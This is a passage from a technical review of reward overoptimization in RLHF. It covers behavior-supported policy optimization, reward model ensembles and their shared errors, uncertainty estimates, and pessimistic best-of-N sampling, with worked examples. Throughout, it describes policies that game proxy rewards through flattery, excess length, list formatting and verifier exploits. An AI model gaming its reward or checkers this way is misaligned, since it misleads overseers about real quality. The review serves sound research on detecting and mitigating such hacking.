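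The evidence for this is weak because, with only three settings, the totals would rise in the same order as β one time in six by chance. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report a significance level below 0.05, which a rank correlation over three points cannot reach. They acknowledge that three settings are too few to establish the shape of the curve they fit to the totals.

More seriously, the gap was negative for most of the training. A negative gap means that the true reward was ahead of the proxy, relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of reward hacking, but the paper describes it as the proxy overestimating true performance. For the least conservative version, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the measure divides by a starting value that was close to zero. Each version has its own starting values, so the three totals are not on a common scale.

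The proposed explanation also lacks support. Entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, was nearly the same for all three versions after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper states that entropy cannot rise with β, but its own proof derives the reverse. Under the KL-optimal formula, entropy should rise with β when the reference policy is varied, because a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets it concentrate on a few high-scoring responses. The most conservative version's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' responses were, although the three reward models disagreed more about them.

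The experiment also used β to set the strength of the penalty in the later training, so the results cannot separate the effect of a conservative starting point from that of a stronger penalty afterwards.

DPO's penalty guards against errors in the reward that the preference data imply, but the reward models in the later stage may make different errors. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to this mismatch, and this part of their argument remains plausible. Testing it would require several runs at each offline penalty strength, with the later penalty held fixed, and a direct report of how many problems each version solved.

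## A support constraint applied to language model tokens

The KL and chi-squared penalties discourage every rare response, whereas a support constraint only rules out responses outside the support. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies such a constraint to language models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), is the most literal transfer of an offline remedy to RLHF.

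### Tokens as actions

Dai and colleagues treat each token, rather than the whole response, as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Choosing a token appends it, so the current state and the chosen token determine the next state. The reward model scores only the finished response, and PPO's critic has to predict that score from a partial response.

The "behavior policy" is the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. Write b(a|s) for the probability that these data continue the text s with the token a. Counting cannot supply this number, because almost any text longer than a few words occurs only once. Dai and colleagues therefore estimate it with the reward model itself, which keeps the original language model's output layer alongside the one that returns a score. Both layers learn from

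loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 · average of −log b(a|s) over the recorded tokens.

The extra term hardly changed how accurately the model predicted preferences.

A KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy, whereas b describes the data used to train the proxy, which can differ considerably from that policy's output. In the experiments, the comparisons come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, while the starting policy is a separate model, Alpaca-7B. A policy might therefore move far from its starting point and still write text that is well represented in the reward model's training data.

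### The minimum value for unsupported tokens

BSPO changes the critic's target to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of Q(s′, a′) over a′ drawn from π, if b(a|s) > 0,

Q(s, a) = Q_min, if b(a|s) = 0,

where Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving the lowest possible reward at every step. Batch-constrained Q-learning leaves unrecorded actions out of its search, while this target keeps them in but ranks them last.

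Suppose a partial answer has two possible next tokens. The supported token leads to a response with a proxy score of 3, and the unsupported token leads to one with a proxy score of 8. Ordinary training favors the unsupported token. BSPO assigns that token a value of −15, the setting used in the experiments, and so favors the supported one. If the policy still picks the unsupported token 10 percent of the time, the partial answer is worth 0.9 · 3 − 0.1 · 15 = 1.2 under BSPO, compared with 3.5 under ordinary training (ignoring the discount). The supported tokens that lead to this partial answer also have lower values until the policy stops picking the unsupported token.

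Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates with this target converge to a single set of values. If each new policy always takes the token with the highest value, it uses only supported tokens, and the values of those tokens are the same as in ordinary training. Each round then improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

"Best" here means having the highest proxy score, and none of the theorems involves the true reward. In the earlier example where a tenth of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, the supported policy with the highest proxy score flatters every time.

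The proofs also assume exact values and a policy that always takes the best token. The version for language models uses PPO, which evaluates a token by a weighted average of the critic's estimates for later states and the score of the finished response. The penalty applies only to the state right after the token, which has a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the unsupported token in the example gets 0.05 · (−15) + 0.95 · 8 = 6.85, which is still higher than 3. The algorithm therefore discourages unsupported tokens but doesn't rule them out, although a single token probably rarely changes the score this much.

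### Agreement between the proxy and the gold model

The method assumes that reward models are unreliable on responses with unsupported tokens. To test this, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training and sorted them by whether they contained any unsupported token. They paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the proxy and a gold reward model gave the same response in each pair the higher score.

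The two models agreed on 75.91 percent of the pairs with supported responses and 58.10 percent of those with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. Two repeats gave 71.56 versus 62.25 percent and 74.81 versus 59.01 percent, so the gap averaged about 14 points across the three runs. On supported responses, the proxy did about as well as on its test set.

Lack of support therefore predicts errors, but this test is weak evidence that it causes them. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and the optimizer selects late responses for their high proxy scores. If the proxy scored the late response higher in every pair, its agreement with the gold model would equal the share of late responses that the gold model scores above the starting policy's. That share falls when overoptimization begins, whether or not lack of support is the cause.

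Length could also produce the gap. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsupported, a 50-token response has a 5 percent chance of containing one, and a 500-token response has a 39 percent chance. PPO's responses in these experiments grew almost to the maximum length. A proxy that overrates long responses would err more on responses containing unsupported tokens, even if no individual token caused an error. A fairer test would compare responses of equal length and proxy score from the same stage of training.

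### Gold rewards under BSPO

In the main experiments, the gold model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It relabeled 30,000 examples, which were used to train proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five baselines: PPO with and without a KL penalty, two ensembles of four reward models, and constrained PPO, which is designed to hold the proxy reward at the level where earlier trial runs began to overoptimize.

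The gold rewards appear as training curves, without final figures. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended highest, while most baselines declined. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward continued to change. BSPO also improved at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to decline.

The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as the baselines overoptimized but stayed low under BSPO. This is better causal evidence than the accuracy test because BSPO intervenes on the tokens that the policy uses. But BSPO also kept responses shorter than plain PPO did, and its published algorithm retains a KL penalty whose strength is not listed in the settings.

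In another experiment, GPT-4o judged the responses, and the proxy was trained on the original UltraFeedback labels. BSPO's responses beat the starting policy's 57.5 percent of the time after 79 training steps and 61.5 percent after 158. The win rate fell from 50.8 to 46.8 percent for PPO and from 53.2 to 51.8 percent for an ensemble that used its members' lowest score. BSPO also had the highest gold reward when 15 percent of the proxy's training labels were wrong, though every method did worse than with clean labels.

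BSPO beat DPO in 74 percent of comparisons and beat DPO with the added supervised loss in 70 percent. Dai and colleagues note that this comparison mainly reflects a difference between families of methods, because DPO does not generate new responses during training.

### Choosing a threshold

A language model's output layer ends in a softmax, which gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has b(a|s) > 0, and BSPO as formally defined is identical to ordinary training. In practice, Dai and colleagues treat a token as unsupported when b(a|s) is at most 0.0001. Thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001 all prevented overoptimization, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. The penalty value mattered less, and values from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

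The workable thresholds span a hundredfold range, which is reassuring, but finding that range required the gold model. A fixed threshold also ignores how predictable the text is. For example, it can allow a wrong city with a probability of 0.0005 after "the capital of France is", yet reject a good name with a probability of 0.00005 at the start of a story.

Small probabilities also add up over a long response. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.2 percent at each step, about 45 percent of 300-token responses drawn from b contain at least one such token. The test would label these responses as unsupported even though they are typical of b.

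The estimate of b can also suffer from extrapolation error. It comes from a pretrained network, so it partly reflects text outside the preference data, and its predictions after an unusual beginning are extrapolations. For example, language models tend to assign high probability to continuing a repeated phrase, so a repetitive answer may appear well supported after the first few repetitions.

### Common tokens in uncommon responses

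A response can pass the test at every token and still be unlike any response in the data. Suppose that responses have twenty places where a compliment would fit, and that each place in the data has a 10 percent chance of containing one, independently of the others. Among 60,000 such responses, probably none has ten or more compliments. But the probability of each compliment is well above the threshold, so BSPO lets the policy include all twenty, and the reward model then has to score a kind of response that was absent from its training data.

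A threshold of 0.0001 allows each token to multiply the coverage coefficient by up to 10,000, so the coefficient can reach 10⁸⁰ after twenty tokens. Offline Q-learning avoids this problem during training because its states come from the data, but a language model generates its own states. Laidlaw and colleagues raised the same objection to penalties on actions alone.

The proxy's good accuracy on supported responses does not rule this out. Those responses came from ordinary PPO, which does not favor supported tokens, whereas training under the constraint favors supported responses that the proxy overrates. Dai and colleagues did not measure the proxy's accuracy on BSPO's own responses. The rising gold rewards suggest that the problem was not serious during their training runs.

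One alternative is to judge the response as a whole. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for responses that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation, using a distance that accounts for how widely the data vary in each direction. It also constrains the policy's distribution in that space instead of penalizing each token. This test could catch the twenty compliments if the representation encodes them.

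A support constraint cannot rule out an error that is already common. Dai and colleagues name their assumption of a well-trained reward model as a limitation. They also name unfamiliar prompts, for which the data may not support any response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic checker accepted 69.5 percent of a starting policy's answers, although only 30.5 percent were correct. Reinforcement learning raised acceptance to 99.4 percent and lowered correctness to 2.2 percent. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong before this training, so constraining the policy to its starting support would have left most of the exploit available.

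### An independent implementation

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own for *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts or to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response.

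| Task and policy | Starting policy | RL with KL penalty | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

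BSPO was the best method tested for one policy, but for two others it fell 14 and 27 points below ordinary reinforcement learning. On AlpacaFarm it left both policies worse than they started. Ono and colleagues got these mixed results even though they used the gold model to pick the best of three thresholds. The last four BSPO figures come from single runs, and the new code may differ from the original. The two large losses may also have occurred because ordinary training already worked well for those two policies, so the constraint mainly excluded good responses.

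Their own method, SignCert-PO, does not need a definition of support. Ordinary training makes a response more likely if its score is above the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO computes the smallest change in the reward model's final layer that would reverse this decision. The size of that change is the distance between the response's score and the group's average score, divided by the distance between the response's internal representation in the reward model and the group's average representation.

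Suppose one response scores 1 point above average and lies 5 units away in that representation, while another scores 0.5 points above average and lies 1 unit away. A change of 0.2 would reverse the first decision, and a change of 0.5 would reverse the second. With a tolerance of 0.3, the method multiplies the first response's advantage by 1 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.5 and the second's by 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, so the first, more unusual response becomes less likely despite its higher score. SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, but with a very weak KL penalty its gold reward collapsed too.

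*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes CALIF, a method related to the support test but looser, which derives bounds on likelihood from sampled reference responses. The starting policy satisfied 22.22 percent of the constraints in a benchmark's instructions. CALIF raised this to 28.78 percent with no loss of response quality, while a KL penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised it to only 23.00 percent.

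Ono and colleagues also give some evidence about what causes the errors. During ordinary training, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's current responses fell toward 50 percent as the KL divergence grew. When they periodically retrained the proxy to suit the current policy, using the method of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, the win rate of the Pythia 1B policy rose from 21.0 to 57.6 percent in a single run. BSPO reached 40.4 percent in the same setting. The gain from retraining supports distribution shift as a cause of the decline, but doesn't show that unsupported tokens are the right way to measure it.

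## Reward model ensembles and the errors their members share

A support constraint needs a rule for deciding which responses the data cover, and that rule can be wrong. With an ensemble, developers instead train several reward models on the same comparisons and measure how much their scores for a response differ. They treat disagreement as a sign that the data did not determine the response's score.

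The reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same language model, but each has its own random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. As with An and colleagues' critic networks, training pushes the models toward similar scores on inputs like those in the training data, but their different seeds can still lead to different scores on other inputs.

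### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to turn the members' scores R₁, …, R_k into a single proxy:

mean score = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k

worst score = min(R₁, …, R_k)

penalized score = mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the strength of the uncertainty penalty. Suppose five members score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

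| Answer | True reward | Members' scores | Mean | Worst | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Odd | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Flattering | 0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean rule ranks the odd answer above the ordinary one, while the other two rules rank it below. All three rank the flattering answer highest. No value of λ changes the flattering answer's lead over the ordinary one, because the members' scores vary equally for both.

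Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An adversary may shift weight toward the members with low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score is

−β · log(average of exp(−Rᵢ/β)).

The exact formula approaches the members' mean score when β is large and their worst score when β is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the penalized score with λ = 1/(2β). For the odd answer with β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.72, while the penalized score with λ = 1/2 is 0.28, because five such scattered scores are far from normal. With λ = 1, the penalized score would be −1.04, which is lower than any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few members, and Hahami and colleagues estimate its relative error at about 71 percent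 for five.

The rules also require the members' scores to be on a common scale. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so one member might add 3 points to every score and then never supply the lowest one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores toward zero.

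### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste et al. repeated Gao et al.'s gold model experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies per ensemble on identical comparisons for 46,000 prompts, changing only the seed. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

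For best-of-N with the 44-million-parameter proxies and N up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30 percent, or up to about 75 percent with flipped labels. The gold score did not decline under the worst-score or penalized rule, but it declined under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and training with it ended with a clearly lower gold score. Ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, and most reasonable values of λ worked.

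The ensemble members also disagreed more when the policy exploited the proxies. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose about 2.5-fold while the policy maximized their mean score, but only about 20 percent while it maximized the penalized score.

These conditions favor ensembles. The labels contained no systematic errors, as in the original experiment, so the results could show that an ensemble helps with missing data and noise, but not how well it works when annotators share a misleading preference.

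### Helping or Herding?

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For the third, they trained the reward model to predict whether a news summary was consistent with its source, using labels on single examples instead of comparisons.

They also varied the pretraining seed, which Coste and colleagues had held fixed. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained a T5 language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" has five members with different pretraining seeds, and a "finetune ensemble" has five members that share a pretraining run.

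The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the one choosing rated its choice higher than models from other runs did, and this gap persisted in larger models. Models that share a pretraining run therefore share overestimates, even when their fine-tuning seeds differ.

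Pretrain ensembles were the better choice. A larger reward model compared the best-of-N summaries with those of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a pretrain ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models won 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for a finetune ensemble and 85.3 percent for the average single model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though taking the mean was usually at or near the top and taking the worst score did less well than the other rules.

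In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than single reward models or finetune ensembles. A larger reward model served as the evaluator. Its score eventually fell for many single reward models and finetune ensembles, but for pretrain ensembles it fell only with the smallest members. The larger reward model detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on the same preferences, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxy can also share its errors.

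Ensembles helped little for the news summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models favored the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

They then looked for changes in the policies' outputs that an ensemble had failed to prevent, and describe five:

- The assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with roughly 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data.
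- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied passages about twice as long from the post.
- News summaries became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers in the source.

Every member of the pretrain ensemble rewarded these changes.

The causes seem to differ. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization amplified that preference far beyond anything in the data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple preference for lists does not explain their increase. Lists were also not rare. A policy that raised their share from 8 to 50 percent and changed nothing else would have a coverage coefficient of only about 3.4, so a support constraint would allow the increase, as the ensemble did. However, Eisenstein and colleagues identified these patterns by how far they departed from the data and did not have people rate each one,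 so some of the lists may have been good answers.

Ensemble members can agree even on responses far from the data, because they may extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose five reward models have learned that each additional 100 words is worth 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points, although people value only the first additional 100. An answer 1,000 words longer then gains 10 points on average. The variance of the gains is 0.5, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.25 points. Disagreement increases with distance from the data, but far too slowly to stop the policy from writing longer answers.

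### Agreement and accuracy

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that disagreement can reveal from the error that it cannot. Suppose each of k members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the mean score's error = σ² · [1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k]

average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/k,

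where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. With five members, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the first quantity is 0.6 and the second is 0.4. If ρ rises to 0.9, the error rises to 0.92 while disagreement falls to 0.08. The ensemble then looks five times as certain and is less accurate.

Adding members to an ensemble cannot remove the errors they share. If the errors of k models have correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces error variance only as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1) · ρ) independent models would. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is two models when ρ is 0.5. Optimization makes the remaining error more important. Under assumptions that include normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean score overstates the quality of the highest-scoring of N responses by at most √(2v · log N) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's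 error. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and ρ is 0.5, the limit for N = 1,000 is 3.7 for a single model, 2.9 for five models and 2.6 for infinitely many.

No calculation on the ensemble members' scores alone can detect an error that all the members share. If every member overrates a response by 1 point, the scores are exactly what they would be if the response were 1 point better and every member scored it correctly. Only outside evidence, such as a human label or an answer that a program can check, can distinguish the two cases.

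In one set of tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the errors were estimated by comparison with another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. On school mathematics problems, ensembles of five reward models chose slightly better answers than single models did, but no rule for combining their scores clearly beat the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so there were few correct answers to choose from.

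Language models that act as judges show a similar pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 15 percent of these 341 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

### Shared features and shared labels

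Most developers cannot afford to pretrain a language model five times, so they build every ensemble member from one base model. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, made three reward models by training copies of one 1.7-billion-parameter model on resampled data. The members of such an ensemble share whatever the base model contributes to their scores.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this contribution can be large. The researchers had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". Across ten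 leading reward models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and words about achievement lower, than those built on Llama did.

To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but then held steady. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then, reward models trained from a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others.

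Five reward models built on Gemma would probably agree that "Love" is the better answer, and a variance penalty would treat their agreement as certainty. An ensemble with different base models would reveal disagreement about this preference. But "Love" and the competing answer are both ordinary responses, so the disagreement would reflect the members' pretraining as well as gaps in the preference data. Penalizing it would therefore also lower the scores of familiar responses.

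The policy often has the same base model as the ensemble's members. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models rank their own base model's responses somewhat higher than other reward models do. Members built from the policy's base model may therefore share a slight preference for the policy's style.

Using different seeds or base models does not remove errors that come from the labels, because every ensemble member trained on those labels can learn the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same public dataset and found that several of the biases it studied also appeared as imbalances in that dataset. It warns that training may turn a small imbalance into a much stronger preference.

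### Cheaper substitutes

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. These methods measure different things, and some don't measure uncertainty.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear scoring layers on a shared network and reports less overoptimization than with a single reward model. The layers' scores can differ because each layer weighs the network's features differently, but not because of anything the features omit.

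Weight averaging combines several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes this as a way to make scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses. Hahami and colleagues point out that the averaged model returns a single score, which no longer shows how much its components disagreed.

*Last-layer uncertainty.* This method measures how well the comparisons cover a response's features. If z is the reward model's internal representation of the response, its uncertainty is

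√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = I + Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, z_w and z_l represent the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose 9,999 comparisons each differ by one unit along a single direction. The uncertainty is then 0.01 for a response one unit along that direction and 1 for a response one unit along a direction absent from the data. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves H unchanged, so mislabeling a comparison does not change the uncertainty estimate.

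Some reward models regularize their hidden states to improve generalization. They keep the base model's text-generating layer and add a training term that preserves its ability to write, but still output a single score. Christian and colleagues found a striking difference between Gemma and Llama versions of such models even after more than 630,000 comparisons. They suggest that the method may preserve the base model's biases along with its features, though they did not test this separately.

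*RewardUQ* (2026) compared last-layer uncertainty with three other methods, including ensembles of small scoring networks. No method was best across all datasets and model sizes. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model already tuned to score responses helped the methods that leave the base network unchanged. Larger models tended to be overconfident. These tests used benchmark comparisons, so they do not show how the uncertainty estimates behave once a policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

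### Uncertainty after heavy optimization

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement among an ensemble's members was only weakly related to the ensemble's error, even on artificial data with known noise. They also found that using disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare brought no significant improvement.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, examined when disagreement between reward models predicts response quality. They trained two reward models with different seeds and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement would mostly have added noise. They then trained a policy to find responses that the first reward model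 scored highly and the second scored poorly, and on those responses the correlation was −0.70.

The second figure is less encouraging than it looks. The search was designed to find errors that the two models did not share, so it could not measure how common shared errors are. The paper also uses the same symbol for the disagreement between the models and for a weighted difference dominated by the second model's score, so part of the correlation may show only that the second model recognized bad responses.

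Ordinary overoptimization also produced different responses than the search did. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal time, only 1.3 percent of its responses to test prompts scored above average on the proxy and in roughly the bottom 5 percent on the gold model, compared with 100 percent for the search. Many of the overoptimized responses were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so a correlation measured on gibberish may not hold for them.

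Training with the penalty also shifts the policy toward responses that the members rate highly and agree on, which include both good responses and ones that all the members overrate. The small rise in variance that Coste and colleagues saw under the penalty is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the scores were accurate. Their gold scores provided that evidence, but a developer without a gold model has only the variance.

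Disagreement may be more useful for deciding what to label. After Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the failures they found to the training data as rejected responses, reinforcement learning ran about three times as long before reward hacking appeared. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two policies for a similar search. The first writes a response that should leave little room for disagreement, and the second reads it and writes an alternative on which the ensemble disagrees as much as possible. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this produced more pairs that exceeded a disagreement threshold and reversed the judge's preference. These pairs are candidates for human labels, so a false alarm wastes one label. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the members may still agree on a wrong preference, which this search would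 miss.

Other signals can separate exploits from good answers when the proxy score cannot. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) collected 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high proxy scores. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. A detector that uses the reward model's internal representations estimated the probability that each response was genuine, averaging 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The representations contained information about these exploits that the score did not use. But the detector learns to recognize exploits instead of estimating the reward model's uncertainty, so its success on these 500 is weak evidence that it would catch exploits unlike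 those it has learned from.

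## Best-of-N sampling with a pessimistic score

When developers train a policy on a penalized score, the policy's responses change along with the score, so a poor result can come from the score or from the training. Best-of-N sampling isolates the effect of the score by keeping the policy fixed. The reward model scores finished responses without bootstrapping, and N alone sets the optimization pressure. Researchers can also draw the candidates once and apply several selection rules to the same set.

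In the 10,000-response example, best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it is drawn, because it has the highest proxy score. The chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − 0.9999^N, which is about 1 percent for N = 100 and 63 percent for N = 10,000. Between those two values of N, the average true reward falls from 0.495 to 0.18, although the policy and the reward model stay the same.

### The best choice of N

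The worst-case lower bound on regret mentioned earlier, ¼√(C · M), comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by Huang and colleagues. C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and M is the proxy's mean squared error.

A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the possible responses fall into 100 equally likely groups, and the proxy scores every response at 0.5. The true reward is 1 in one group and 0.5 in all the others, so M = 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. A policy that answers only from the good group has C = 100 and earns a reward of 1, but the scores don't identify that group. Any selection rule gives at least one group a probability of 1 percent or less. If that is the good group, the rule's expected reward is at most 0.505. The shortfall is then at least 0.495, close to √(C · M) = 0.5.

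Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that its regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/√M)/N + √(N · M).

The first term reflects the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the comparison policy's responses. The second term follows from the coverage bound, because best-of-N's own coverage coefficient is at most N.

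Suppose C is 10 and M is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is 0.2 for N = 100, 0.33 for N = 1,000 and 1 for N = 10,000, while the lower limit, √(C · M), is 0.03. With the best N, the bound is proportional to the cube root of M, while the lower limit is proportional to its square root. Dividing M by 100 therefore divides the bound by 4.6 and the lower limit by 10.

A better proof could not close this gap, because some proxies cause a loss of about √(N · M). For a given N, suppose a proxy overrates only one response, which the reference policy gives with probability 1/N. If the proxy overrates it by √(N · M), just enough to rank it first, the mean squared error is (1/N) · N · M = M, as required. The response appears among N draws about 63 percent of the time, and best-of-N picks it whenever it appears. With M = 0.0001, the average loss is about 0.06 for N = 100 and 0.32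 for N = 2,500.

A small N avoids this loss but may miss rare good responses. Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of failure to prove that, for every N, there is a case in which the regret is at least about the cube root of M. However, the case depends on N, so the theorem doesn't imply a decline for every reward model. If a proxy's errors never affect the top of its ranking, a larger N does no harm.

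### Sampling from the chi-squared policy

In best-of-N, one number controls both how widely the method searches and how much it trusts the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate these with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the chi-squared policy described earlier without training a new model. Its steps are:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the proxy r.
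2. Give each response the weight w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β), choosing the cutoff c so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the responses in random order and accept each with probability w(y)/W, where W is the weight of the highest possible score. Return the first response accepted.
4. If no response is accepted, return another random draw.

In the 10,000-response example with β = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.4. An ordinary response has a weight of (0.5 − 0.4)/0.1 = 1, and the bad response has a weight of 6, which is also W. The algorithm therefore accepts an ordinary response one time in six and the bad one whenever it comes up. Whether N is 100 or 10,000, it returns the bad response about 0.06 percent of the time, which matches the earlier chi-squared calculation. (β is twice as large here because Huang and colleagues halve the divergence.)

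They prove that the regret is at most a constant times

√(C · M) + β · C + M/β,

provided that N is at least about 1/β times a logarithm. Beyond that point, more draws cannot push the regret above the bound. Setting β to √(M/C) makes all three terms equal, so the algorithm matches the lower limit up to a constant. A developer knows neither M nor C, however, and has to find β by trial.

The same sampling procedure would be impractical with a KL penalty, because the weights grow exponentially with the score. With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, it could require about e¹⁰ (22,000) draws, compared with about 10 for the chi-squared weights. Both counts omit a logarithmic factor.

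Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level multiple-choice questions. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew N of them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single random response, for Mistral-7B at N = 8,192. The pessimistic columns use the best β tested.

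| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
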